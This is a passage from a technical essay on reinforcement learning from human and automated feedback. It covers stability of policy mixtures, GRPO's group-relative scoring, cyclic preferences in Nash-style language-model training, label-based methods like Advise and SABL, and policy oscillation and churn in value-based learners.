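Here E_π averages over policies drawn from the mixture, and d^π′(s) is the discounted share of time that the alternative π′ would spend in state s. Δ_π(s,π′) is the average advantage, under π, of the actions π′ takes in that state. The local gap replaces d^π′(s) with d^π(s), the share of time that the deployed policy spends in s. Local stability therefore rules out gains from small changes, but a larger change could still produce a gain by leading the learner to different states.

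Mandal proves that a simple algorithm makes a mixture locally stable in any environment, however abruptly it responds. In each state, the algorithm multiplies the probability of action a by exp(η w(s) Q(s,a)) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here η is a step size and w(s) is the share of time the deployed policy spends in s. After T deployments, the local gap of an even mixture of all the policies is at most

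(1/(1 − γ)²) √(S ln A / 2T),

where A is the number of actions. With ten states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound falls to 1, a tenth of the highest possible value, after about 35,000 deployments.

Mandal shows that global stability can be impossible, using an example generated with the help of the AI model Fable 5. In the simplest case, a learner must survive two stages to earn a reward. Each stage has two actions, one safe and one fatal. The first action is safe at both stages in version 1 of the environment, and the second action is safe at both stages in version 2. The environment is always the version in which the deployed policy is less likely to survive.

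Suppose the learner's policy at each stage is very close to a coin toss, with half of the policies leaning slightly one way and half the other. The learner then faces each version of the reward half the time.

| Alternative | Survival in version 1 | Survival in version 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at both stages | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| First action, then a coin toss | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
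| First action at both stages | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The mixture can be made arbitrarily close to locally stable because changing only one stage gains nothing, but changing both stages together doubles the chance of survival.

No other mixture avoids this. Any deployed policy survives at most a quarter of the time, because it always faces whichever version is worse for it. But in any mixture, at least one version makes up half or more of the draws, and a policy that always took that version's safe action would survive all of those draws.

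This failure depends on transitions that respond to the policy. Mandal shows that if the transitions vary only within a narrow range of width ε_P, the same algorithm without the factor w(s) brings the global gap down to a floor of γε_P/(1 − γ)³. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this floor is 9, and the largest possible gap is 10. Mandal calls a floor proportional to ε_P unavoidable, but the proof covers only learners that see a limited number of trajectories, about 83 for 20 actions and ε_P = 0.1. For learners with unlimited data, the two-stage example proves a smaller floor, proportional to ε_P².

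A trainer's feedback changes only the rewards, so ε_P is 0 and the floor disappears. The theorem then guarantees globally stable mixtures even for a trainer whose standards jump. With exact advantages, the global gap equals the best policy's task reward minus the average task reward of the policies in the mixture, so the algorithm must learn the task, at least on average. But it needs an estimate for every action in every state while the trainer's standards stay fixed, and a program can supply these estimates much more easily than a person can.

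### Deploying one policy

A stable mixture does not guarantee that any of its members is stable on its own. In the prediction example, if someone picked 0.5 from the mixture and always used it, the outcome would be 1 every time, and retraining on those outcomes would move the prediction to 1. Averaging the policies into one doesn't solve this either, because the environment may respond to the average differently than it did to any of the original policies.

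The operator therefore has to keep drawing models. This is practical when the system deals with many separate people. Farina and Perdomo describe schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. A school could draw a model for each student, who would respond only to that model's prediction. Storing the policies may be a burden, because under Mandal's bound, halving the gap requires four times as many.

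A single trainer who remembers earlier episodes is a harder case. Mandal assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn for the current episode, and excludes environments that respond to the mixture as a whole. People in the dog study judged a step against what the dog had done in earlier episodes, so their baseline would depend on previous draws. An operator who needs one policy for such a trainer could look for a fixed point that chooses actions at random. Such a fixed point exists if the feedback varies continuously with the policy. Regularization can make retraining converge to a policy near it, but that policy takes worse actions more often.

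## Language models scored against their own current version

A company training a language model can measure how good the model currently is by running it repeatedly on the same prompt (the user's question or instruction). The model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible answer. Some training methods give each answer a fixed reward, then subtract the average reward of several answers from the same model. Others score an answer by how often it beats the current model's answers. Both signals change as the model improves. Subtracting the average is harmless, but scoring by win rate can make the policy cycle.

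### Subtracting the group's average

Suppose a model attempts a math problem eight times, and an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method for training models to reason, subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts from each reward. If one attempt is correct, it scores 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Once seven are correct, each correct answer scores only 0.125. The score for a correct answer shrinks as the model gets better at the problem, much as an animal trainer gives less praise for a behavior the animal has learned.

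This doesn't mislead the learner. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that in a group of K answers,

reward − group average = ((K − 1)/K) × (reward − average of the other answers).

The model generates the other answers independently, so their average doesn't depend on the answer being scored. The average cancels out of the expected update, as the trainer's baseline did in COACH. The factor (K − 1)/K only changes the size of the step.

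GRPO also divides each score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is √(k(K − k))/K when k of the K answers are correct. A lone correct answer among eight then scores about 2.6, and if seven of the eight are correct, each of those seven scores about 0.38.

When groups are large, the division changes what training maximizes from the average success rate p to the average of 2 arcsin √p, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work. An extra percentage point on a problem the model solves 5% of the time then counts 2.3 times as much as one on a problem it solves half the time. Bay and Yearick calculated that, across 215,608 real math problems, very easy and very hard problems supply 24.7% of the training signal with the division, up from 13.9% without it.

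Both objectives rise with p on every problem, so the division changes which problems get priority, but correct answers still count as better than wrong ones. Bay and Yearick's formula implies the same for small groups. Some methods also discard groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that this distorts the scores even after division. On a problem with a 5% success rate, a wrong answer has a true advantage of −0.05, but its average score in the remaining groups of eight is about −0.15 before division, which still has the correct sign.

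Dividing by the group's standard deviation can do more damage when rewards are graded and noisy. With only two answers, it reduces the scores to +1 for the higher reward and −1 for the lower, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Suppose a safe answer always earns 1, while a risky answer earns 3 40% of the time and 0 otherwise. The risky answer has the higher average, 1.2, but the safe one wins 60% of their comparisons. Training would favor the risky answer without the division, but favors the safe one with it because the average score then depends only on how often an answer wins.

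### Three styles that beat each other in a circle

Other methods deliberately use win rates as rewards. Direct Nash Optimization, which Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rewards an answer according to its chance of beating one drawn from the current policy. *S-SPPO* (2026) estimates this chance by drawing five answers to each prompt and averaging each one's win rate against the others. The current policy always averages 50% against itself, so its average training score can't show whether it is improving.

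Suppose a model can answer in three styles. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time.

| Current policy | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 30% | 70% | C |
| Always C | 30% | 70% | 50% | B |
| Always B | 70% | 50% | 30% | A |
| A third each | 50% | 50% | 50% | Any |

A learner that always switches to the best reply cycles endlessly from A to C to B and back to A. The even mixture is the only fixed point. A trainer who compares each new policy with the one before it sees a 70% win rate every time, which looks like steady progress. Against the original "always A" policy, the win rates repeat the sequence 70%, 30%, 50%. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) describes the mistaken assumption that beating the latest version means beating all the earlier ones.

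Such a circle can arise even if every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank the styles A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. Automatic judges can produce circles too. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found inconsistent preferences in GPT-4-Turbo and more of them in the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. They were generally more common when the compared models were closer in quality. Answers from a single model are often close in quality, so comparing a model with itself may be especially prone to these inconsistencies.

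Even when each response has a fixed average reward, preferences can form a cycle if the learner sees only which response won. Suppose a noisy judge gives response A a score of 2, 4 or 9, response B 1, 6 or 8, and response C 3, 5 or 7, with each response's three scores equally likely. All three responses average 5, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

The cycle disappears if A instead beats C 70% of the time. "Always A" is then its own best reply, since B and C each win only 30% of the time against it. A learner that starts with B switches to A, and one that starts with C switches to A either directly or after first switching to B.

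With more styles, a learner that jumps to the best reply can still miss the style that beats all the others. Suppose A beats B, C and D 55% of the time, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B 70% of the time. The best reply to B is then D, not A, and the learner keeps cycling among B, C and D. A learner that multiplies each style's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate does reach A if its steps are small. A's win rate stays above 50% while the policy uses any other style, so A's share keeps growing.

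### A policy-gradient learner can circle too

COACH did well with exact advantages because the differences in task value between actions remained after the baseline had canceled out. Win rates in the three-style example leave no such fixed differences. If the policy uses the styles with probabilities a, b and c, then

w(A) = 0.5 + 0.2(b − c),
w(B) = 0.5 + 0.2(c − a),
w(C) = 0.5 + 0.2(a − b),

and the gap between the first two is

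w(A) − w(B) = 0.2(1 − 3c).

A scores higher than B when C's share is below a third, and lower when it is above.

If a policy produces 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, their win rates are 52%, 44% and 54%. With a learning rate of α, COACH changes the three preferences by an average of +0.010α, −0.018α and +0.008α. Because A beats B, A's win rate falls below 50% as B becomes rarer. C then takes over, until B becomes the best reply to C. With very small steps, the policy circles the even mixture without getting closer, and larger steps make it drift outward.

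Subtracting a group average doesn't help. Gao and colleagues prove that when the scores are win rates within the group, GRPO multiplies the scores' effect by K/(K − 1). They also prove that its expected update doesn't climb toward the maximum of any objective. Such an objective could exist only if adding more of B affected A's score in the same way as adding more of A affects B's. Here, adding more of B raises A's score, but adding more of A lowers B's.

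Other policy-dependent rewards do have an objective. Gao and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters using a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. Any two answers differ from each other equally, so a change in either one's probability has the same effect on the other's reward. In all 12 runs where they had a formula for the final policy, training settled at the predicted policy, with a total error in the probabilities of at most 0.018.

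A policy can also converge to the wrong distribution of answers, which a check for oscillation would miss. With two answers per group, both get the same bonus for being different, and subtracting the group's average removes it. In another experiment, the model answered survey questions as a random adult from a given country and was rewarded for reproducing the spread of real people's answers. Trained by GRPO with two answers per question, it gave the majority answer almost every time, and its squared error rose from 0.197 to 0.491. Crediting each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward instead reduced the error to 0.081.

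This means that, in the earlier cases, interpreting feedback as a judgment of change from the current policy protects a learner when the trainer's baseline shifts, but not when the trainer's ranking of behaviors shifts. A trainer who wants speed after seeing careful behavior, and care after seeing fast behavior, may have no fixed task reward in mind and could keep COACH oscillating too.

### What Nash-style methods prove

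A Nash equilibrium is a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. In the example, the equilibrium is the even mixture. If one style beats all the others, the equilibrium is to always use that style. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, credit Munos and colleagues with introducing this goal to language-model training in 2023. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) says that training toward this equilibrium removes the need to assume that one reward explains all preferences, but requires cautious updates if the last policy is to converge.

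The basic self-play method updates the policy by

new π(y) ∝ π(y) exp(w(y)/c),

where a larger c means smaller steps. This is a no-regret algorithm, so the average of all its policies converges to the equilibrium. The latest policy can keep circling, as Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*. Storing every version of a large model to use that average is impractical, so most developers want the last policy to converge.

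A penalty for leaving a reference model, usually the model before this training began, can make that happen. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study an update in which the reference probabilities are proportional to

π_current(y)^ρ × π_original(y)^(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0 the reference never moves, and at ρ = 1 it is always the current model. The new policy maximizes its win rate minus c times its distance from the reference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. In a three-style circle with an even original model, they prove that the policy keeps oscillating if

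ρ² + m²/(3c²) > 1,

where m is how far each win rate exceeds 50%, here 0.2. A separate theorem guarantees convergence if c is large enough. For the example, the two results give these thresholds:

| Reference | Oscillation proved | Convergence proved |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (ρ = 0) | c below 0.115 | c above 0.173 |
| Mostly the current model (ρ = 0.9) | c below 0.265 | c above 1.73 |
| Current model (ρ = 1) | Any c | Never |

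These figures apply when all the comparison answers come from the current model. Drawing half of them from a fixed source would halve every threshold.

The penalty also biases the policy toward the reference model. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on three answers that beat one another in a circle, with win rates of 90%, 90% and 80%. The equilibrium probabilities are 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Iterative DPO, which repeatedly trains the model to favor the winners of paired comparisons, jumped between policies that each gave a single answer almost every time. Two gentler methods, iterative IPO and SPPO, kept cycling. INPO, which adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, converged, but not to the equilibrium.

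Both Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues solve this by moving the reference in stages. They keep the reference fixed until the policy settles, make the settled policy the new reference, and repeat. They prove that the last policy then converges to the equilibrium of the original game. This is consistent with the last row of the table, where the reference moves after every update and the policy never has time to settle.

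Zhou and colleagues use a look-ahead instead. Their method makes a trial update, calculates win rates against the trial policy, and uses them to update the pre-trial policy. Near the even mixture in the three-style example, with c = 1 and the current model as the reference, the ordinary update increases the distance from equilibrium by about 0.7% per round. The look-ahead reduces it by about 0.7%, because the learner responds to where the policy is heading. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with exact win rates, the last policy can get as close as desired to the original equilibrium if the penalty is small enough. Noisy win rates leave some error.

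The proofs have limits. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show that standard iterative methods can perform exponentially worse as the penalty shrinks, because they may not explore enough, and propose a method that avoids this. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that self-play among more than two players is not generally guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Real training also only approximates the exact updates, and Tsai and colleagues say that the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization doesn't inherit the guarantees of the theoretical one.

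### Has anyone measured a cycle in a real model?

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have documented a full cycle of this kind in a trained language model. Most experiments are short and measure whether the model improves.

| Study | Model | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 rounds | Win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% |
| Tsai and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 3 rounds | Win rate against GPT-4o rose from 6.8% to 18.4% |
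| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 3 rounds | Wins against the starting model rose from 51.8% after round 1 to 79.5% after round 3 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 4 rounds | Average score on six benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 10 passes through the data | Win rate against the starting model reached 77.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2-1.5B | Up to 42 rounds | Early gains, then declines |

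Steady gains against a fixed opponent are some evidence against a fast cycle, since a policy that returned to its starting point would lose them. But three rounds may be far too few to reveal a slower cycle. In the three-style example with c = 1 and the current model as the reference, one cycle near the even mixture takes about 55 rounds, so three rounds cover about a twentieth of it.

Tsai and colleagues' runs were also unlikely to cycle because the researchers had GPT-4o rate each answer against written criteria instead of calculating win rates. Ratings put the answers to a single prompt in order, so they can't form a circle, and they are close to a fixed reward if the judge applies the criteria consistently. These were single runs from 2024, and GPT-4o also judged the final results.

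Zhou and colleagues report that the preference model they used as a judge behaved non-transitively. Their evidence is that one method, MPO, did slightly worse than another, Nash-MD, against the starting model but won 51% to 54% of their direct comparisons. This conflicts with the idea that a single quality score determines every win rate. However, the results contain no cycle, since both methods beat the starting model and all the methods in the table can be ranked so that each one beats every method below it.

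The 42-round experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest to a real test. They split about 64,000 instructions into six parts and used one per round. The model wrote five answers to each instruction, and a separate preference model compared every pair to pick the best and worst for training. Iterative IPO improved quickly at first, then fell behind while its answers grew much longer. Two versions of INPO declined after about 30 rounds, which the researchers attribute to convergence or overfitting. Their own method kept improving until the sixth pass through the data.

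The INPO version with the weaker penalty corresponds to c = 0.002 and ρ = 2/3 in Chen and colleagues' formula, well within the range where a circle of 70% preferences would cause oscillation. The INPO researchers reported no cycle. The judge's preferences may have been mostly consistent, or each round may have moved the model much less than an exact update would. The researchers may also have missed a cycle, because they compared each version with the best versions from seven methods and not with all its predecessors.

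Chen and colleagues found widespread oscillation in simulations of four-answer choices, not in trained models. They took people's ratings of real answers and compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen criterion, such as helpfulness. This produced 118 sets of preferences with a cycle and 4,924 with a strongly consistent ranking. Over 3,000 rounds, the policies for the cyclic sets varied more on average when the reference followed the current model more closely or the penalty was weaker. For the consistent sets, the same changes made the policy concentrate on the best answer. The 118 cyclic sets show that mixing criteria can create cyclic preferences, but not how often people's actual choices form them.

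To test directly for a cycle, researchers could save the model after every round and have one judge compare all the saved versions on new prompts. They would have evidence of a cycle if each version beat the one before it and the last version lost to the first. A decline followed by a recovery would not be enough, since overfitting can cause that.

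## Which readings of feedback give a stable fixed point

A score of +1 from a trainer could mean that a step has a reward of 1, that it is better than the learner's usual choice, or that it is correct. The learner has to assume one of these meanings before it can update. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* divides methods into those that treat feedback as reward-like and those that treat it as value-like. A reward covers only one step, so the learner has to add up the rewards that follow, but an action value already includes those later rewards, so adding up values counts them more than once.

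The table compares six readings. The intended policy is the one that earns the most task reward.

| What a score means | Is the intended policy a fixed point? | Learners that reach it | If the trainer meant something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Yes | Q-learning with enough random tries; policy-gradient learners, at least up to a local optimum | Praise for correct steps can make the learner circle, and current advantages can make it switch |
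| Action value, Q^π | Yes, if the learner doesn't add up later scores | Learners that rank actions using fresh scores for each policy | Given plain rewards, the cart takes 5 at the middle exit and never reaches the 10 behind the gate |
| Advantage over the current policy | Yes, and no worse policy is one | COACH; value-based learners that discard old scores | Plain rewards make it short-sighted; praise that fades separately for each habit leads to a mixture |
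| Advantage over the optimal policy | Yes, and the scores never change | Almost any learner, with any discount factor | If every score is a little too high or too low, the learner may never finish, or finish too early |
| Correct or incorrect | Yes, if the labels follow a fixed target | Learners that count labels; Q-learning, if the task never ends | Later criticism has to outvote early praise for a half-right action |
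| Win rate against the current policy | Only if no other policy beats it | Learners that take small steps, if one answer beats all others | A safe answer that wins often can displace one with a higher average reward |

The action value is not measured against a baseline that shifts with the learner's choices at the current state. At the cart's fork, the three exits are worth 2, 5 and 7.2 however often the cart takes each one, so the cart would not alternate between them. These values change only when the cart's behavior at the gate changes. If the cart learns to push every time there, the value of the right exit rises to 9, and a learner that rejected this exit earlier has to try it again to discover the change.

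*Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) describes TAMER's method as equivalent to learning Q*, the action values under the best policy, which stay fixed as the learner's policy changes.

### Labels as evidence about a target

A learner can also treat "right" and "wrong" as evidence about the policy the trainer has in mind. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced an algorithm of this kind called Advise. (Their "policy shaping" has nothing to do with the animal trainers' schedule of the same name.) Advise assumes that the trainer knows the right action and that each label is accurate with probability C. If an action has Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, those labels alone make it right with probability

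C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, one "right" gives an 80% probability that the action is correct, and three give 98.5%. The strength of the praise doesn't affect this probability, so one weak reward after many strong ones would have made the TurtleBot more confident about staying still.

When only one action per state can be right, Advise also counts the labels for the alternatives. It makes the probability of each action proportional to C^Δ for that action, times (1 − C)^Δ for each of the others. In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, the trainer praised B once while action C was the habit, and A once while B was the habit. With the accuracy C set to 0.8, Advise would then choose A and B with probability 4/9 each, and action C with probability 1/9. The average task reward of this policy is about 0.71, so the next A gets "right" and the next B gets "wrong", and either label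 puts A ahead. The learner that averaged its scores alternated forever from the same starting point.

But old labels keep their full weight. If the trainer praises B 20 times before expecting anything better, A needs 21 "right" labels to overtake it, unless the trainer also starts to criticize B. Advise can't represent a change in the trainer's standards, so it treats the later criticism as mistakes.

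Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. On a scale where 0 is learning without feedback and 1 is the best possible result, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger when every action got an accurate label. Converting the same labels into rewards gave 0.54 and 0.11. When half the actions got a label and 80% of the labels were accurate, Advise still did better in Frogger, but the two methods scored about the same in Pac-Man. The simulated trainer used a fixed list of best actions, so these results don't show how either method would perform with a trainer whose standards rise.

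A trainer's silence can also be evidence about an action. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, classified 227 people by how they trained: 125 usually rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, 93 usually responded to both, 6 mostly just punished mistakes, and 3 rarely responded. With a trainer from the largest group, silence after an action suggests that it was wrong.

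The SABL algorithm uses three probabilities: that the trainer misjudges an action, that the trainer stays silent after judging it correct, and that the trainer stays silent after judging it incorrect. Suppose these are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. The trainer then stays silent after a correct action with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and after an incorrect one with probability 0.74. Each silence multiplies the odds that the action is incorrect by about 2.8. If the trainer is equally likely to stay silent after either judgment, silence carries no information about whether the action is correct.

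In a user study, people taught a virtual dog to chase rats that approached from 12 directions. The dog learned the whole task in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% and 19% for two learners that treated feedback as numerical reward. A second version, I-SABL, infers how the trainer uses silence from situations where explicit feedback has already revealed the correct action. In a later study with more experienced dog trainers, who tended to ignore mistakes, I-SABL succeeded in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%.

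Both versions assume that feedback depends only on the situation, the action and the target. This assumption fails when praise fades because the learner has mastered an action. With the probabilities above, each reward multiplies the odds that the action is correct by four, so three rewards multiply them by 64, while four silences divide them by about 66. If a trainer rewards the dog for three correct actions and then stays silent for the next four, the learner would end up slightly less confident in the correct action than when it started. A learner could avoid this by treating silence as criticism only for actions it hasn't yet mastered.

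### Optimal advantage mistaken for reward

Many systems learn from people's choices between two short clips of behavior. The usual method fits a function g that gives every step a number, so that

P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(sum of g over clip 1 − sum of g over clip 2),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It then treats g as the reward and trains a learner to collect as much of it as possible. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what happens if people instead prefer the clip with better decisions. In that case, g estimates the optimal advantage, A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s), where V* is the value of a state under the best policy.

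At the cart's fork, the best policy is worth 9, so the optimal advantages are −7 for left, −4 for middle and 0 for right. At the gate they are 0 for pushing and −10 for giving up. In every state, the best action scores 0 and every other action scores less. If a learner sums these scores, its total can't exceed 0, and it reaches 0 only by choosing the best action at every step. The exact optimal advantage therefore works as a reward, and the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best. The scores also stay the same as the learner improves.

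The estimate g is less safe. If the two clips are equally long, adding 1 to every value of g raises both sums by the same amount, so the comparisons don't determine where zero should be. Suppose a dog can walk a four-step lap that wastes 1 point per step, so the exact advantages add up to −4. If g is too high by 1.5 at every step, the lap earns +2, and a learner that adds up scores will circle forever, as in the garden. If g is too low at every step, the learner has a reason to end the task quickly, even if it ends badly.

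Knox and colleagues trained on simulated preferences in 1,080 runs across 90 small grid worlds. They compared a learner that used g as a reward with one that took the action with the highest g in each state. They predicted that the first learner would never finish if some loop had a positive total g, and would always finish if every loop had a negative total. Whether this helps or hurts depends on whether the learner should finish. The two learners performed differently in 75 runs, and the researchers correctly predicted which did better in 73 of them. In the other two, the difference was small.

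Directly choosing the action with the highest g removes the problem, since adding the same constant to every action's g doesn't change their order. When the designer needs a reward, the researchers suggest including clips that continue past the end of the task, with a score of 0 for every step after it. In their tests, this moved the highest g in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. They advise against subtracting the highest g in each state by hand, because that could change the best policy if people's preferences did reflect reward.

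The same argument suggests another interpretation of how companies have trained chatbots. The standard procedure scores each reply separately and ignores the rest of the conversation. That is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because the benefit of a good reply may come several turns later. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already accounts for that benefit. This would explain why the procedure works, but the grid-world experiments don't show that people judge chatbot replies this way.

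### Working out what a trainer means

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a learner could infer the type of feedback with a probabilistic model and adapt to the trainer during training. I-SABL does part of this by inferring what silence means. Advise assumes a single trainer whose accuracy, C, is known in advance. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends Advise to estimate a separate C for each trainer while learning which actions are best, and to request labels where the learner is most uncertain. With simulated trainers, the extension learned faster in most of the tasks tested.

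Neither method estimates a trainer's baseline. If a trainer first praises a mediocre step and later criticizes it, the labels contradict each other, and Erskine and colleagues' model would count the trainer as inaccurate. The estimate of C would move toward 0.5, the value at which labels carry no information, and the learner would start to ignore a trainer who had been consistent all along.

A learner could identify the baseline by changing its policy on purpose and asking for scores on the same actions again. The cart's two policies at the fork show what each reading predicts:

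| What a score means | Middle exit, early policy | Middle exit, later policy | Right exit, early policy | Right exit, later policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Action value | 5 | 5 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Current advantage | +1.58 | −1.02 | +3.78 | +1.18 |
| Optimal advantage | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Label | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| Win rate | 75% | 25% | 95% | 70% |

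Under the current-advantage reading, both scores fall by 2.6 when the policy improves, so the difference between them stays at 2.2. A trainer who was just getting tired might give weaker scores for both exits, but would have no reason to start criticizing the middle exit after praising it. Real scores would be noisier than these, and the trainer would need time to notice each change of policy, so the test works best with two policies that differ a lot, like the routes in the dog study.

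### Testing the case for advantages

Reading feedback as an advantage seems the best default when a trainer compares the learner with its own past. This reading allows for rising standards, but the case for it depends on three assumptions.

The trainer needs to have a fixed task reward in mind. There is none when three styles of answer beat each other in a cycle, and COACH then cycles too. The feedback also has to subtract the same baseline from every action. If the trainer instead withdraws praise from each habit separately, COACH learns the wrong mixture of actions.

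The trainer is also assumed to know the learner's current policy. This knowledge matters less at the state where the learner is choosing, because an error in the baseline there cancels out of COACH's average update. Even a trainer who compares each action with the previous one leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the learner's earlier choice doesn't influence the current one.

Misjudging what the learner will do later is more serious. If the trainer believes that the cart pushes at the gate only half the time, when it actually pushes 80% of the time, the middle exit looks best and the feedback teaches the cart to go there. As the cart learns to do so, it visits the gate less often, and the trainer gets fewer chances to notice the mistake. To avoid teaching the cart to take the middle exit in this example, the trainer has to believe that it pushes at the gate more than 5/9 of the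 time.

The zero point matters for the faster version of COACH that ran on the TurtleBot. Suppose a learner takes B 90% of the time and A 10%, and the task reward is 0.6 for B and 1 for A. The exact advantages are −0.04 for B and +0.36 for A. Now suppose the trainer adds 0.1 to every score out of friendliness.

| | Average change for A | Average change for B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact advantages, either version | +0.036α | −0.036α |
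| 0.1 added, basic COACH | +0.036α | −0.036α |
| 0.1 added, faster version | +0.046α | +0.054α |

In the faster version, the worse action now gains more than the better one. People easily make errors of this size. For example, the trainers in Ho and colleagues' longer experiment kept praising a dog that had been perfect for a week. A learner with this update should keep a running average of the scores in each state and subtract it from each new score before using that score. Basic COACH doesn't need this correction as long as it keeps trying both actions.

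### Switching when the reward is fixed

A learner can switch policies forever even if every score is a fixed task reward. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* gives an example with two roads, each with two stops. The left road's rewards are −1 after the first stop and +1 after the second, for a total of 0. The right road's rewards are −1 and then +3, for a total of 2. The learner estimates the remaining reward at each stop and takes the road whose first stop has the higher estimate.

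The learner has only two numbers for the four stops. The first stop on the left road and the second stop on the right road share one number, and the other two stops share the other. After each choice of road, the learner fits both numbers to the stops it visits.

| Road the learner takes | Estimate for first left and second right stops | Estimate for first right and second left stops | Road that now looks better |
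|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Right | 3 | 2 | Left |

The estimates are correct only for the road the learner is on, so the learner alternates between the roads forever, even without noise or changes in the rewards. If the rewards along each road are reordered without changing that road's total, the learner can instead get stuck on whichever road it starts with, or always end up on the worse one.

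*Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) explains what happens when the estimates change gradually. It divides the possible estimates into greedy regions, each containing all the estimates with the same greedy policy. In the road example, the two numbers are a point on a plane, and the line where they are equal separates the region for going left from the region for going right. Within a region, learning pulls the point toward a target, which is the estimates that fit that region's policy. Here each target lies in the other policy's region, with (0, 1) the target for going left and (3, 2) the target for going right.

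Whichever road the learner takes, its estimates therefore move toward the line and cross it, and then the other target pulls them back. If we ignore random tries, the estimates end up near (1.5, 1.5) and keep crossing the line in small steps. This is called chattering, because the estimates barely move but the policy keeps switching. The learner takes each road about half the time and earns 1 on average when it could earn 2. A smaller learning rate makes the steps smaller but doesn't stop the switching.

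Gopalan and Thoppe's example has two states and two actions, and the learner's formula can represent the correct values exactly. They trained a variant of DQN, a version of Q-learning originally built on a neural network, three times from the same starting point. One run found the best policy, one settled on a suboptimal policy, and one kept switching between two suboptimal policies. They prove that the estimates converge to the correct values if the learner instead keeps a separate table entry for each state-action pair.

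Separate numbers for the four stops would also fix the road example. Large problems need some sharing of numbers, so another option is to train on a fixed mix of data that doesn't follow the current policy. This stops the switching, but the learner may not choose the better road. If 40% of the trips in the data go right, the two estimates are 1.2 and 1.4, and the learner correctly chooses right. If 60% go right, the estimates are 1.8 and 1.6, and it chooses left.

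Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommends grouping similar states into a smaller problem and solving that problem. The policies are guaranteed to converge, and the error bound is smaller by a factor of one minus the discount factor, so it is a tenth as large when the discount factor is 0.9. The road example also groups states, but it oscillates because its learner refits each group to the road it currently takes, whereas Bertsekas's method solves one fixed smaller problem. The quality of the answer still depends on how well the groups fit the task.

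Counting policy changes is more complicated with large neural networks. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that a single update changed the greedy action of a DQN-type learner in about 9% of states on Atari games. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000. The changes continued late in training, when scores had stopped improving.

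Most of this churn remained when the researchers froze the distribution of the data, and also when they replaced the learner's moving targets with fixed records of past returns. It dropped sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear formula, and it also dropped when they used a method that widens the gaps between action values. So a fixed data mix, which stops the alternation on the two roads, would not stop churn in a deep network. Removing churn is not always desirable either, because churn makes the learner try different actions. Many of the learners still did well without deliberately trying random actions, but most collapsed when the researchers also reduced the churn in their behavior.

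### Diagnosing the cause

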